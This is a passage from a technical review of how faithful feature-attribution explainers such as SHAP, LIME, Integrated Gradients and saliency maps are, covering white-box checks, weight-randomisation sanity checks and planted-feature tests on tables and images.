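
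### A missing bar and reversed signs

The contributions of a single feature show how an error would appear in a chart, which an average distance does not. The Boston data include a column called B, calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the neural network used it to predict house prices. Carmichael and Scheirer compared the explained contributions of B with the true ones across the data set. They divided the typical error by the spread of the middle half of the true contributions, so an error of 1 equals that spread. SHAP's error was 0.129, SHAPR's was 1.68, LIME's was 3.04 and MAPLE's was 3.59. LIME found roughly the average contribution but not how it varied between towns, and MAPLE failed to detect the effect.

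A chart with no bar for B doesn't look wrong. Someone checking the model for racial bias, and hoping to find none, would probably find the chart reassuring and have no reason to question it. Even an accurate bar would be hard to interpret. The column records 1,000 times the squared difference between the proportion of Black residents and 0.63, so towns with 53% and 73% Black residents have the same value, and the bar can't show whether a larger Black population raises or lowers the predicted price.

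Carmichael and Scheirer also looked at the single worst explanation from each method for the Boston GAM. The worst explanations from PDP, LIME and SHAPR gave several effects the wrong sign, so a feature that had raised the predicted price appeared to have lowered it, or the reverse. MAPLE's worst explanation identified only a few of the important features correctly, while SHAP's was still fairly accurate. The researchers argue that an explainer's worst explanation limits its usefulness when the stakes are high.

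A reversed sign is easier to notice in some columns than in others. Most people would question a chart in which debt improved a credit score. But one of the Boston columns measures access to major highways, and a viewer could accept either sign there, because highway access could plausibly raise a house's value by shortening journeys or lower it by adding noise.

People may also remove the errors that look odd and leave the others. LIME's results depend on how wide a neighbourhood it samples, and SHAP's depend on how it summarizes the background data. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that practitioners can adjust these settings until the explanations "look right". This selects for plausibility, because nobody can choose the most faithful settings without already knowing how the model works.

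### Accurate sums and unfaithful scores

Carmichael and Scheirer published the same correlations between the accuracy of explainers' sums and the faithfulness of their scores in the 2021 and 2023 versions of their paper, but defined them differently. In 2021, both the text and the table's caption describe a correlation between an explainer's accuracy and its cosine distance from the truth. In 2023, the caption still refers to distance, but the text refers to cosine similarity.

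The choice of definition reverses the meaning of the results. For the neural network on the COMPAS data, the correlation was 1.0. If this were a correlation with distance, the explainers with the most accurate sums would have had the least faithful scores. But SHAP had the smallest distance in that row, and it is unlikely to have had the least accurate sum because Kernel SHAP forces its scores to add up to the right total. The definition in the 2023 text therefore fits, unless the researchers recorded accuracy as an error, which would lead to the same conclusion. With five explainers and no ties, a rank correlation can only change in steps of 0.1, yet the paper reports 0.995 and 0.351 for Boston and 0.410 for MNIST. These values may be averages of several correlations.

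They did not ask anyone how convincing the explanations looked, so their conclusion that a "plausible" explainer need not be faithful is about explainers whose sums are accurate.

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, found a clearer case of an accurate imitation of a model producing unfaithful explanations. They tested an explainer called ACV, which trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to imitate the whole model and then looks for small sets of features that are enough to determine the prediction. The researchers tuned the forest until it reproduced the model's outputs fairly accurately. Even so, the forest computed its outputs differently from the linear models on three of their seven regression tables, where none of the features that ACV selected were among those with the largest weights.

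### Why SHAP does so well

SHAP's near-zero errors partly reflect the design of the check. In a purely additive model, suppose the explainer reveals feature i and breaks its links with the other columns. The expected output changes by the same amount whichever features are already known, because the other terms don't depend on feature i. Averaging over all orders therefore leaves that amount unchanged:

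$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(x_i)]$$

This is the true contribution minus its average, so when Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back, the result is exactly $C_i$. Kernel SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of subsets, but this adds little error when the model is additive, because Kernel SHAP's regression fits a sum and the model is also a sum.

The same argument applies to interactions after MatchEffects has grouped the features. A feature's Shapley value in a sum of effects is the sum of its Shapley values in each effect, and its value is 0 in any effect that doesn't contain it. Within an effect, the scores add up to the effect's contribution minus its average. Exact link-breaking Shapley values would therefore have a distance of 0 for every model in the check, however many interactions the model contained.

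All of SHAP's errors in this check are therefore estimation errors. They can grow with the number of interactions because the regression no longer fits perfectly, so its result depends on which subsets the software samples. One of the synthetic formulas was x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, whose effects all fall into one group. SHAP's total moved rapidly away from the true one as one variable approached zero, and the average cosine distance was 0.492. Exact scores would have given the right total. The likely cause is the average that SHAP subtracts. SHAP worked from a summary of the data, and the average of a quotient such as x₄/x₁ depends heavily on a few rows where x₁ is close to zero.

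SHAPR does worse on the synthetic and Boston data for different reasons. The synthetic columns are independent, which makes the link-respecting and link-breaking Shapley values equal, so SHAPR's errors there are estimation errors. The Boston columns are correlated, so its distances of 0.111 and 0.209 may arise partly because SHAPR estimates a different kind of Shapley value from the one the check treats as the truth.

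### What additive scores lose

SHAP can do well on this check and still describe interactions poorly. One example is the model f = x₁·x₂, where the two columns are independent and both average zero. If only one feature is known, the expected output is zero because the other feature averages zero. The expected output changes only when both are known, so the Shapley rule gives each feature half of the output. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6 and the scores are 3 and 3. The additive model 1.5x₁ + x₂ has the same output and scores at that point, but it responds differently when the features change.

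| | x₁·x₂ | 1.5x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley scores | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Output after setting x₁ to its average | 0 | 3 |
| Output after reversing both signs | 6 | −6 |

The two bar charts are identical, and both are exact. Someone who read the product's chart as a sum would expect the output to fall to 3 when x₁ returned to its average, but it would fall to 0. MatchEffects can't detect this because it compares only the sum of the two scores with the true contribution of 6, so scores of 100 and −94 would also pass.

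The check penalizes LIME more heavily. Very close to (2, 3), the best linear approximation to the product is 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6. Both slopes are correct, but multiplying them by the features' values gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output. The intercept of −6 would correct the total, but it belongs to neither feature. Some of LIME's large distances may therefore come from cases like this one, where LIME estimates the local slopes accurately but the check compares them with a different quantity.

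Interactions between features can produce opposite explanations of the same real prediction. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% probability of survival. They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down, a method that reveals the features in a single chosen order and records how much each one changes the average prediction.

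| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down, class before age | Break Down, age before class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | +0.41 | +0.81 | +0.27 |
| Sex | +0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | +0.24 | −0.07 | +0.48 |

LIME's chart might make a viewer suspicious, because it shows the boy's age lowering his chances and his sex raising them, although the crew gave women and children priority for the lifeboats. The two Break Down charts look sensible, but they differ on whether travelling in second class helped him. Gosiewska and Biecek give a convincing story for each. One is that most second-class passengers were adults, so being a child there greatly improved his chances. The other is that most children travelled in third class, so a child in second class was better off than most. Age and ticket class interact in the model, and Break Down assigns their joint benefit mainly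 to whichever comes later in the order of features.

The researchers' own method, iBreakDown, looks for such interactions. For two features it calculates

$$\Delta^{I}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j] + \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The interaction is the joint effect of the features minus their separate effects. At (2, 3) it is 6 for the product and 0 for the additive model, so it distinguishes the two models, which had the same bar chart. For the boy on the Titanic, iBreakDown drew a single bar of 53.5 percentage points for age and ticket class together.

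### The best explainer depends on the definition of truth

Other white-box checks have put LIME ahead of SHAP. In part of their experiments, Velmurugan and colleagues trained linear regression models on seven tables and treated the features with the largest coefficients as the truly important ones. They then measured precision, the share of an explanation's top features that are truly important. On a table of students' test scores, LIME's precision was 1.00 and SHAP's was 0.08. On a table of solar flares, LIME's was 1.00 and SHAP's was 0.16.

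SHAP's scores were correct by its own definition. In a linear model, they depend on how far each value is from the average, so a loan applicant with an average income would get a score of zero for income even if the model weighted income more heavily than any other feature. The researchers recognize this and suggest that SHAP is better suited to people who have to act on a prediction than to engineers inspecting a model.

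They also tested decision trees, where they counted a feature as important if the tree used it to reach the prediction. SHAP's precision was at least 0.92 on all 14 tables, but it often missed most of the important features. On census data about adults' incomes, its top features included only 19% of those the tree had used. The scoring method exaggerates these misses because it counts only features whose SHAP scores are close to the highest. Still, people who read only the tallest bars can be fairly confident that the tree used those features, but they may have missed others it used.

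Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used a definition closer to Carmichael and Scheirer's but did not subtract the average. They trained logistic regression models on 20 tables and defined each feature's true contribution as its weight times its value, measured in log-odds because these models are additive on that scale. The average rank correlation with the true contributions was 0.497 for LIME and 0.396 for SHAP.

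One of their examples shows why the average matters. A model has two yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 0.422, and the explained case has the values 1 and 0. Under their definition, the true contributions are 0.422 and 0, so only the first input matters. If each input equals 1 half the time, exact SHAP scores would be +0.211 and −0.211, so the inputs would matter equally. Both answers are correct, but they are measured from different reference points.

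The ranking also changed with how the researchers scaled the columns before training. LIME did better than SHAP with standardized columns. When the researchers scaled every column to the same fixed range, LIME's correlation fell to 0.150 and SHAP's was 0.397. With a third scaling method, LIME's was 0.315 and SHAP's was 0.618. The scaling hardly affected how well the models predicted.

In the main comparison, a simpler method, local permutation importance, beat both. It replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. Its correlation for logistic regression was 0.55, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues could not explain why it did so well. For an additive function, though, this average change is the same size as the exact SHAP score, with the opposite sign, and they compared only sizes. The gap between 0.55 and SHAP's 0.396 must therefore come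 from how the software calculated the scores or from the rows it used as background. If so, the estimation error was large even for one of the simplest models in use.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated three kinds of table and trained a neural network on each. Each table had 20 columns, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The outcome followed a linear rule in the first kind, a non-linear rule in the second, and a rule made mostly of products of two columns in the third. The scores below are average rank correlations with the true importance of the columns.

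| Explainer | Linear | Non-linear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |

LIME did slightly better than SHAP on the linear rule and much worse on the interactions. SHAP gave irrelevant columns 16% of the total score with the linear rule and 50% with the interactions, while LIME gave them 17% and 63%. This fits the pattern that Carmichael and Scheirer found, but it is weaker evidence because the explanations were compared with the rule that generated the data rather than with the network.

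Katakam had added random noise to the outcomes, but the networks for the non-linear and interaction tables still got every training example right. They were only about 85% accurate on new data, so they had evidently memorized some of the noise, and they may have used the irrelevant columns to do so. An explanation that gave those columns high scores could therefore be faithful to the network. Katakam also invented AGOP-IxG, the method with the best correlations. It filters out directions in the data to which the network rarely responds, so it would do well on a test that treats every score for an irrelevant column as an error.

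Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared explainers on 32 real tables. They didn't know each feature's true contribution, so they altered features and measured how well the changes in the output followed the explainers' scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. For cases that all the models predicted correctly, the averages for groups of models, sorted by predictive performance, ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME and from 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP. A method that replaces one feature at a time scored between 0.81 and 0.94, but the researchers point out that the measure works almost the same way.

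Pereira and colleagues found that explanations tended to score worse on tables with more columns, though the relationship was only weak to moderate. This may be partly because they gave LIME and Kernel SHAP 200 altered samples per explanation, far too few to determine each column's score in one table with 1,776 columns. Their results lend some support to the finding that errors grow with the number of features. They don't test whether errors grow with interactions, because nobody knows which interactions the models contained.

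### Digits treated as a table

The MNIST results allow a small comparison between tables and images. Carmichael and Scheirer shrank pictures of the digits 0, 1, 5 and 8 to 12 by 10 pixels and gave the explainers the 120 brightness values as if they were columns in a table. The network's filters each covered two neighbouring pixels and did not overlap, so the model summed 60 effects, each an interaction between two pixels. The check could compare only the total for each pair.

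SHAP's average distance on the digits was 0.049, more than 16 times its largest distance on any of the tables. The researchers attribute the greater difficulty to the number of features and interactions. The other four explainers did at least as well on the digits as on some of the tables. LIME's distance of 0.253, for example, was smaller than its distance for any of the three GAMs. These results give little reason to think that image explanations are less faithful in general, and they cover only tiny pictures and explainers that ignore pixel positions.

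Carmichael and Scheirer drew heatmaps of the worst MNIST explanation from each method. Every method reversed the sign of at least a few pairs of pixels, and PDP was the most extreme case. SHAP's worst map also exaggerated some contributions. A viewer of a table may expect debt to lower a credit score, but few people would know whether to expect two particular grey pixels to count for or against a 5. A heatmap that showed only the size of each score would also hide the reversed signs.

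## Heatmaps of images that look right and are wrong

Nobody can calculate the true contribution of every pixel in a large image classifier, so white-box checks don't work for heatmaps of ordinary photographs. Researchers can still test whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with two randomisation tests. They scrambled the weights of a trained network in one and trained a new network on shuffled labels in the other, then drew the heatmaps again. If the heatmap of a bird looks the same for a trained network and for one with random weights, a viewer can't use it to learn what the trained network found in the picture.

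### Scrambling the weights

The researchers start with a trained network, a picture and a heatmap of the prediction. They replace the weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers and redraw the heatmap for the same picture. Then they randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. In a variant, they randomize only one layer. For photographs, they used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

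They used four measures of similarity between two heatmaps. Two of these are rank correlations, which rank each heatmap's pixels by score and compare the rankings. A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. One of the two used the signed scores, and the other used absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows at the same place in both maps. For windows A and B it is

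$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2ab + c}{a^2 + b^2 + c}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + k}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + k}$$

Here a and b are the average scores in the two windows, var is the variance within a window, cov is the covariance between the windows, and c and k are small constants. The first fraction is close to 1 when the windows have similar averages, and the second when their high and low scores fall in the same places. The fourth measure, based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), records the directions in which the scores change most sharply in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels. It then correlates the records for the two maps, so it responds mainly to outlines. When the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, all four measures were within 0.002 of zero, so a similarity of 0.4 is far above chance.

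The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same on every network and data set, even when all the weights were random. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero along the way, which gives crisp pictures. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also stayed almost the same. In one example, a network estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray, and the guided backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map with random weights.

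For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, the result depended on the measure. Their signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But their absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity stayed high, and the bird's shape remained visible after several steps of scrambling. The measures also gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues say it passes, yet on Inception its SSIM stayed as high as that of the two guided methods. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, which differ little within a small window.

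### Training on shuffled labels

In the other test, the researchers shuffle the labels among the training pictures, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7. They train a new network until it gets more than 95% of these labels right, which it can only do by memorizing the pictures. On new pictures, it does no better than chance. They then compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the heatmaps were the same as those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, they could not explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

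Gradient maps changed a lot, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, many scores changed sign, but the digit stayed easy to see. The researchers think an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing that applied to new images.

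### Why the object appears whatever the model has learned

Multiplying scores by pixel values is enough to make an object's shape appear in a heatmap. The handwritten digits in these data are white on a black background, and black pixels have the value 0. Gradient × input therefore gives every background pixel a score of 0, whatever the model's weights are, so only the digit can be coloured.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose 20% of an image's pixels are white, the rest are black, and two networks' gradients are independent random numbers. The black pixels tie for last place in both maps, so the rank correlation of the absolute scores is 0.98. With signs included, it is about 0, because each white pixel is as likely to be positive as negative in either map. Adebayo and colleagues found the same split between absolute and signed scores for Integrated Gradients. When they multiplied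 pictures by random numbers, the picture's structure dominated the result, especially when most pixels were 0.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much Integrated Gradients maps of photographs are affected by multiplying by x − x′, the difference between the picture and the baseline. This factor does not depend on the network's weights. They scrambled the weights of an Inception network and drew the maps with and without the factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third scrambled layer on, and their SSIM with the original was almost half as high as with it. They recommend that users look at both versions.

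Without the factor, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Including the factor is also justified. In a linear classifier of digits, a black pixel contributes nothing, so a perfectly faithful map has the shape of the digit. A viewer is mistaken to take that shape as evidence that the model recognized the digit.

Outlines can also appear without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter over a picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter's weights for the nearby responses that are above zero. In an evenly lit area the responses are alike, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some responses are above zero and others are not, so the gradient changes.

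The table shows this calculation for a row of eight pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right. The brightness at each end continues beyond the row, and each filter covers three neighbouring pixels.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient with filter (3, 1, −3) | 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
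| Gradient with filter (−3, −1, 3) | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The filters are exact opposites, so one network responds only where the other doesn't, but both maps highlight the same four pixels around the edge. Some filters don't mark the edge. With (−2, 1, 2), for example, the gradient is 1 everywhere. But a real network has thousands of filters, and many of them will mark the edge even if their weights are random.

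Explainers that only run the model can also produce heatmaps that look right and are wrong. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP usually score super-pixels, which are patches that software cuts along the boundaries in the picture before the model runs. The model can therefore affect only the colours of the patches, and their borders match the picture whichever model is explained.

### Neat maps and noisy maps

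A heatmap that lies neatly on the object is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can do so without any information about the model. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) includes a fixed map of the picture's centre among the methods it compares. In the pointing game, which measures how often a map's highest score lies on the object, the centre map scored 0.692, while LIME scored 0.773 on one network and 0.802 on another. Assuming that the subject is in the middle of the picture is therefore enough to get most of LIME's score.

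Heatmaps can also become neater without becoming more faithful. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tuned a new explainer for a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of square patches, by choosing the settings that placed the scores best on the objects. This raised the share of the scores on the object from 0.509 to 0.711 but slightly worsened the results of removal tests. The paper cautions that a sharper map can leave out evidence outside the object that the network used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports that engineers in factories commonly present heatmaps of defects without checking whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction.

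The opposite mistake is to reject a faithful map because it looks wrong. Gradient maps of photographs are often speckled because the gradient in deep networks varies erratically from one pixel to the next. A viewer may take the speckle for a fault in the explainer. It is faithful to the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in that image, although few people who look at a heatmap want to know about changes that small. A faithful map can also miss the object altogether, as with the digit classifier whose largest contribution came from a corner pixel.

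A heatmap can look like the output of an edge detector and still depend on the model. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like traced outlines, so the researchers scrambled all the network's weights and redrew the maps for 100 ImageNet pictures. The new maps had a correlation of only 0.278 with the originals, and the regions highlighted in both made up 4% of the combined highlighted area. The original maps were therefore not just edge detection.

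### Objections to scrambling

A test that compares maps can only be as good as its measure of similarity, and SSIM favours noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this from its formula. If the scores in two windows vary independently, their covariance is 0, and the second fraction shrinks to

$$\frac{k}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + k}$$

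which is close to 0 unless the windows are almost flat. An explainer that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result while ignoring the model completely. The speckle in gradient maps gives them part of the same advantage over smoother maps.

Cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance, has the opposite weakness, because lists without negative numbers tend to point in similar directions. Two maps made of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which used medical images, the network's built-in maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals after complete scrambling, but the rank correlation was negative. The highest-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of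 another network, and only SSIM showed a change for its new explainer, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56. Reporting a single measure can therefore make a failed test look like a pass, or the reverse.

Binder and colleagues also object that a partly randomised network keeps some of what it learned. When they randomised every layer of the network VGG-16 above layer 12, the heatmaps still highlighted facial features and the outline of a fish, and still barely highlighted a lake surface and grass. The maps should look like this, because the higher layers can't respond to a plain stretch of water if the lower layers don't.

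Large activations also tend to keep their influence when a network's weights are randomized. If one unit's activation is four times as large as another's and both receive random weights from the same bell curve, the larger one contributes more, in absolute terms, 84% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past its weights. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap barely changed. A faithful heatmap should not have changed much, so an explainer could have done better on the test only by being less faithful.

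These arguments are strongest when only some of the layers are random. They are weaker as a defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when all the learned weights had been replaced with random ones. A random network keeps its architecture, and its filters still respond to edges, but a map that shows only this is useless to someone who wants to know what the network learned from training.

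*Playing the Network Backward* tests a heatmap separately from the calculation behind it. After the researchers scrambled all of a vision transformer's weights, one explainer's maps still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. The paths along which the explainer passes credit from the output back to the pixels had changed about as much as they differ between fully random networks. The calculation therefore depended on the weights, but much of that dependence disappeared when the explainer added the paths into one score per pixel. The researchers accept that this doesn't fix the map, which is all a viewer sees.

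A related complaint is that people may blame the explainer for something the model did. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that a network may still make meaningful predictions after randomisation, so its explanations need not change. Testers can address this by reporting the randomised model's accuracy. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does so for a classifier whose explanations score parts of an object and pairs of parts. When the researchers replaced what it had learned about each class with random values, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 1.5% on birds and from 91.6% to 1.5% on aircraft. With accuracy that low, unchanged explanations would have been the explainer's fault, but the rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0 for both birds and aircraft.

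Results also vary with the network and the order of scrambling. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, scrambled a small image classifier starting from the input end, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had mostly started from the output. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as its SSIM fell to around 0.1. It also passed the test with shuffled labels, with an SSIM of 0.252 compared with 0.401 for Integrated Gradients. Binder and colleagues had suggested that starting from the input might be the better test because it removes the strong responses that otherwise carry through the random layers.

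### Several objects in one picture

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the original results were due to the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so if a random network responds to whatever is there, its heatmap will show the digit, and so will the correct heatmap for a trained network. The two heatmaps then match even if the explainer is faithful to both networks. ImageNet has a similar problem because many of its photographs contain one centred object.

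They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. For one task, they split ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five. Each picture combined a photograph from the first group, such as an espresso, with one from the second, such as a baboon, in random positions. The correct label was always the object from the first group. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy on new ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

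In the examples shown, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon. With a random network, or one not trained on the pairs, they highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation therefore passed the redesigned test. In another task, the network had to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing, and its guided backpropagation maps of complete digits differed clearly from those of a random network.

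Yona and Greenfeld tested only two explainers and judged the maps by eye, without similarity scores. The correct map is also less certain than it seems, since a network could use the baboon to identify which half to ignore. Still, the result shows that guided backpropagation is not simply an edge detector, which would outline the baboon every time.

The method's ability to distinguish an espresso from a baboon doesn't make it safe for ordinary photographs, and it didn't make the bone-age map more informative. When a picture contains a single object, an explainer that depends on the model may still produce the same map for a trained network and a random one. Viewers can therefore learn little about the model from a map that covers the only object in a picture, whichever explainer produced it.

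### What a pass is worth

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight scrambling among its tests of faithfulness. Researchers now scramble whole networks or single layers, work through the layers in either direction, and sometimes average the results over noisy copies of the image for stability. Passing the test shows that an explainer's output depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way.

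An explainer that got every sign wrong would still pass a test that checks whether heatmaps change when the model's weights change. Suppose it calculated each pixel's true contribution and then reversed its sign, so that evidence for a cat appeared as evidence against. Its maps would change exactly as much as correct maps when the weights changed, so it would get the same rank correlations and SSIM as a perfect explainer.

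Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether scrambling has an effect, not to rank the explainers that pass. Their own comparison supports this, since guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient on scrambling but better on a removal test. Yona and Greenfeld reach a similar view because both of their explainers passed, and the test then gave no reason to prefer either.

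*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) combines weight scrambling with an easier check, in which the researchers shuffle a picture's pixels and expect the heatmap to change. An edge detector would pass it because its output depends only on the picture.

### Planting a mark that the model must use

In a planted-feature test, the tester adds a known mark to the data and arranges the labels so that a model can succeed only by using the mark. After training, the tester confirms that the model has learned to use it, then checks whether the explainer gives it a high score. Unlike scrambling, this test can show that an explanation points to the wrong place, because the mark gives the tester something closer to a right answer to compare it with.

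Yona and Greenfeld built a test of this kind from handwritten digits. They randomly added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture. They trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit, and each was right 99% of the time on new pictures. Because the digit did not help predict the shape, the network that classified shapes must have relied on the shape itself.

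The same picture therefore has two correct heatmaps, one for each network, and an explainer that highlights everything visible must be wrong about both. In the examples, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. It is less clear what a map should show when the right answer is that nothing was added. A bold shape that determines the answer on its own is also an easier case than most real predictions, which combine many weaker clues.

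Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, plant a rule in the labels and leave the inputs as they are. They used film, phone and book reviews, represented as word counts, so each review is a row in a table with a column for every word. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick two words at random, and give every training review that contains them the rarer label, positive or negative.
2. Train a model on the altered labels.
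3. Check on new reviews that the model follows the planted rule at least 90% of the time, and start again if it doesn't.
4. Explain predictions for reviews whose label the rule had reversed, and record what share of the two planted words is among the highest-scoring words.

The models followed the rule 95% of the time on average. Because the test doesn't use a model's internals, it works for forests and other tree models as well as for neural networks. The researchers also tried it on logistic regression and single decision trees, where they could read the true explanations directly from the model, and those explanations got perfect scores.

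On single decision trees, LIME and SHAP found the planted words more often than a simple greedy method, which removes the words that change the output most, one after another. On most random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, the greedy method did best. Sippy and colleagues found this surprising because the greedy method ignores interactions between words, and the planted rule is an interaction. The method may have done well here because removing either word is enough to break a rule that needs both. Sippy and colleagues used five random rules for each combination of model and data, explained 50 reviews for each rule, and warn that the ranking may not hold for images or health records.

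Correlated columns are the main difficulty. If two words always occur together and the rule uses one, the model may learn the other, and the test then penalizes an explainer that correctly identifies the word the model used. Sippy and colleagues reply that this affects all explainers equally on average. If two explainers each pick one of the two words at random, a single rule has a 25% chance of wrongly favouring the second explainer, and the chance of this happening n times in a row is 1/4ⁿ.

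That reply fails when the explainers being compared treat correlation differently. Shapley values that preserve correlations would rank both twins near the top, so the planted word would always count as found. Shapley values that break correlations would pick out only the word the model used, which about half the time would not be the planted one. The test would then favour the explainer that gives a high score to a word the model never used.

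### Randomisation tests on tables

Decision trees can be tested by training them on shuffled labels, since they have no layers to scramble. A lender that uses a forest of these trees could shuffle the record of which past borrowers defaulted, train a second forest of the same kind on it and compare the two forests' explanations for the same applicants. If the explanations hardly differed, the lender would know that they did not depend on the link between the columns and defaults.

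The lender would have to discover this from the numbers. With photographs, people could see that something was wrong because the bird still showed in the heatmap after the network had been randomized. A bar chart for a forest trained on shuffled defaults has the same column names as any other, so it gives no similar visual sign of the error. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye compared heatmaps with SSIM in their image experiments but used bar plots for California house prices, because people can't read tabular features directly as they can images.

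Researchers tested how much the scores in explanations varied between several versions of the same small neural network, rather than the scores themselves. They expected explanations of a damaged model to be less certain, so the scores should vary more. When the versions came from training the network repeatedly, the variation did grow after scrambling and after training on shuffled labels, for both guided backpropagation and LIME. When the versions came from drawing the weights at random around learned values, the explanations became more consistent as the researchers scrambled more layers. A user who took agreement between versions as a sign of quality would have trusted those explanations more as the model got worse.

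Multiplying by the input affects tables too. Suppose an applicant's income is two standard deviations above average and her age is half a standard deviation above. A linear model with random weights, applied to standardized columns, will give income the longer bar 84% of the time. The chart mainly shows that her income is unusual, just as the digit's heatmap mainly showed which pixels were white. The bars still show each column's contribution correctly, and a viewer would probably find a long bar for income convincing.

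Chance agreement is also far more common with a few columns than with thousands of pixels. Rahnama recommends rank correlation for tables, because charts usually list the columns in order of importance. But if an explainer ranked three columns at random for each of two models, the orders would be identical one time in six, and their correlation would be at least 0.5 half the time. For d columns ranked at random, the standard deviation of the correlation is

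$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d-1}}$$

The standard deviation of the correlation between two random rankings is 0.71 for three columns and 0.23 for twenty. For a picture with 50,176 independent pixels it would be 0.004. With a small table, a tester therefore needs to repeat the randomisation many times, rather than scramble the model once, before concluding that an explainer has passed or failed.

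## What people notice when an explanation is wrong

Anyone who saw the bird still visible in a scrambled network's heatmap could tell that something was wrong, but only by comparing two maps, and a user normally has just one. There is a simple argument that errors should still be easier to see on images than in tables. The argument is that viewers know where the object is, the heatmap shows which part of the picture the model used, and wrong heatmaps miss the object. Viewers could therefore catch a wrong heatmap by checking whether the highlighted area lies on the object, whereas a bar chart has no object to check against.

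### Checking a heatmap against the object

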